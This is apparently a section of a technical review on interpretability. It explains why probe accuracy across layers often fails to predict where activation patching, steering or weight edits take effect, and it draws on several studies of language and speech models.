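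In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) found a wide gap in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B between where a partner's expertise is easiest to read and where swapping activations strongly affects the final layer. They had the model play both sides of 28 research discussions between people of four levels of expertise. Probes for the partner's level were most accurate at layer 8 (79%, against 25% from guessing) and close to chance by layer 40. Swapping activations at layer 8 moved the expertise read from the final layer by 1% of the full difference, while swapping them at layer 36 moved it by 86%.

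Some of this contrast follows from the method. They added the difference between the source activation hₛ and the target activation hₜ to the target:

hₜ + (hₛ − hₜ) = hₛ

This replaces one activation with the other. The effect is measured at the last layer, so an exchange there must give an effect of 1, and an exchange in the layers just before will usually give nearly 1, whatever the attribute. An exchange at layer 8 leaves 71 layers in which attention can bring back the original information from the rest of the dialogue, unless the exchange covers every position. The result is still evidence that layer 8 is not where the model acts on expertise, but it doesn't show that the model starts using expertise at layer 36.

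*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how exchanging only one direction of an activation can create an effect that the network never produces itself. Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, where a varies between inputs but affects nothing, and b controls the output but is always 0. The source is (1, 0) and the target is (−1, 0). Replacing the whole target with the source gives (1, 0), so b stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. Replacing only the target's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1), so b becomes 1 and the output changes, even though b was 0 for both inputs.

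The same problem occurs in real networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case where exchanging one direction in a feedforward layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while exchanging the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%. Comparing the effect of exchanging a direction with the effect of exchanging the whole activation at the same place is therefore a useful check.

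Interventions often produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this can happen in a simple case where natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one natural point with the second coordinate of another can produce a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. They also found unnatural activations with three popular intervention methods. Such activations are harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the difference activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

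### Steering along a direction

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction such as a probe's weight vector and α sets the strength. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared the best layers for probing and steering in three models that process text, sound and images. In a 28-layer Qwen model, with layers numbered from 0, emotion probes worked best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20. The table shows how much steering towards joy raised the probability of joy that a separate classifier assigned to the model's text.

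| Steered layers | Change | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold difference between steering four middle layers and steering the single most readable layer. Comparing layer 18 with layer 27 is fairer and gives a ratio of about seven, but with 30 prompts the two intervals overlap. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later block can build on the change.

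Across the three models, the best steering layer was between 48% and 74% relative depth, while the best probing layer ranged from 29% to 100%. In one model, the probing peak was at an earlier layer than the steering peak. In the Qwen comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the probes on sounds or images and tested them on text, so an ordinary text probe might peak elsewhere.

The layers where probes do best are sometimes also the best layers to steer. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested language models that generate text by gradually filling it in. In one model, MDLM, probes did best at layer 8 but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In another, SEDD, steering worked best at the readable layers, changing the output by 90.8 points at layers 8 to 10, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7. The paper attributes this difference between the models to the training loss. That would fit the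 large effect of training on depth curves, but two models aren't enough to establish it.

A failed steering attempt is hard to interpret. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer along a probe's weights changed the probe's reading there, but the change disappeared within a few layers. Steering several layers at once made the change last through to the output. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found no effect from steering along a probe's direction at any strength. Exchanging activations, however, did change the model's answers at certain layers, so the model may have used the information in a form that a single direction does not capture.

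A positive control helps detect a faulty method. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers first tried to steer a model's answer just before the model wrote it, where steering should have worked. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from their steering experiments.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Locating information by its effects isn't a reliable guide to where to intervene either. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of exchange. In one example, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original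 activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

Hase and colleagues next edited the model's weights at one layer to make it give a false answer, and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

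These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because edits were over 96% successful on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For these, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

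Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have accumulated, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do. If so, finding where a model stores a fact is a different problem from finding where to edit it. They didn't use probes, but if a layer's measured effect on the answer doesn't predict the best place for an edit, there is little reason to expect a probe's peak to predict it.

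### Why researchers still start with probes

Probes take little computation. In Leela's chess network, exchanging each of the 64 squares at each of the 15 layers takes 960 runs per puzzle, while recording the activations for probes at every layer takes one run. A researcher can therefore try many targets with probes and run the more demanding tests on only a few.

How much a depth curve helps in finding the best layer to steer varies. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of two speech models. For speaker gender in Whisper, the rank correlation was zero, and probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 while the benefit of steering peaked at layer 23. For speaker age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*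 (2026), a probe scored perfectly at layer 5, where steering had the largest effect, but it was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, so it identified the right region but not the specific layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by using probe performance to choose the layer for detection and measured effect to choose a block of five layers for steering.

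Some probe results predict the results of later experiments. Arnold and Sha's value curves matched the layers that could stay frozen, and adding probe vectors to the Sokoban agent's memory redirected its plan.

Even a direction that affects behaviour can mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an activation h as a sum of features dᵢ, of which only a few have a non-zero strength fᵢ at a time. The probe's reading splits up in the same way:

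wᵀh ≈ Σ fᵢ (wᵀdᵢ)

They ranked the features once by the size of wᵀdᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and once by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes in fᵢ. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

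The shared features had an advantage because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was smaller (12.2% compared with 8.5%) when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. But the features that ranked high only for the probe still flipped several times as many answers as random ones, so the probe helped narrow the search among 16,384 features even where its top-ranked features were not the most influential ones.
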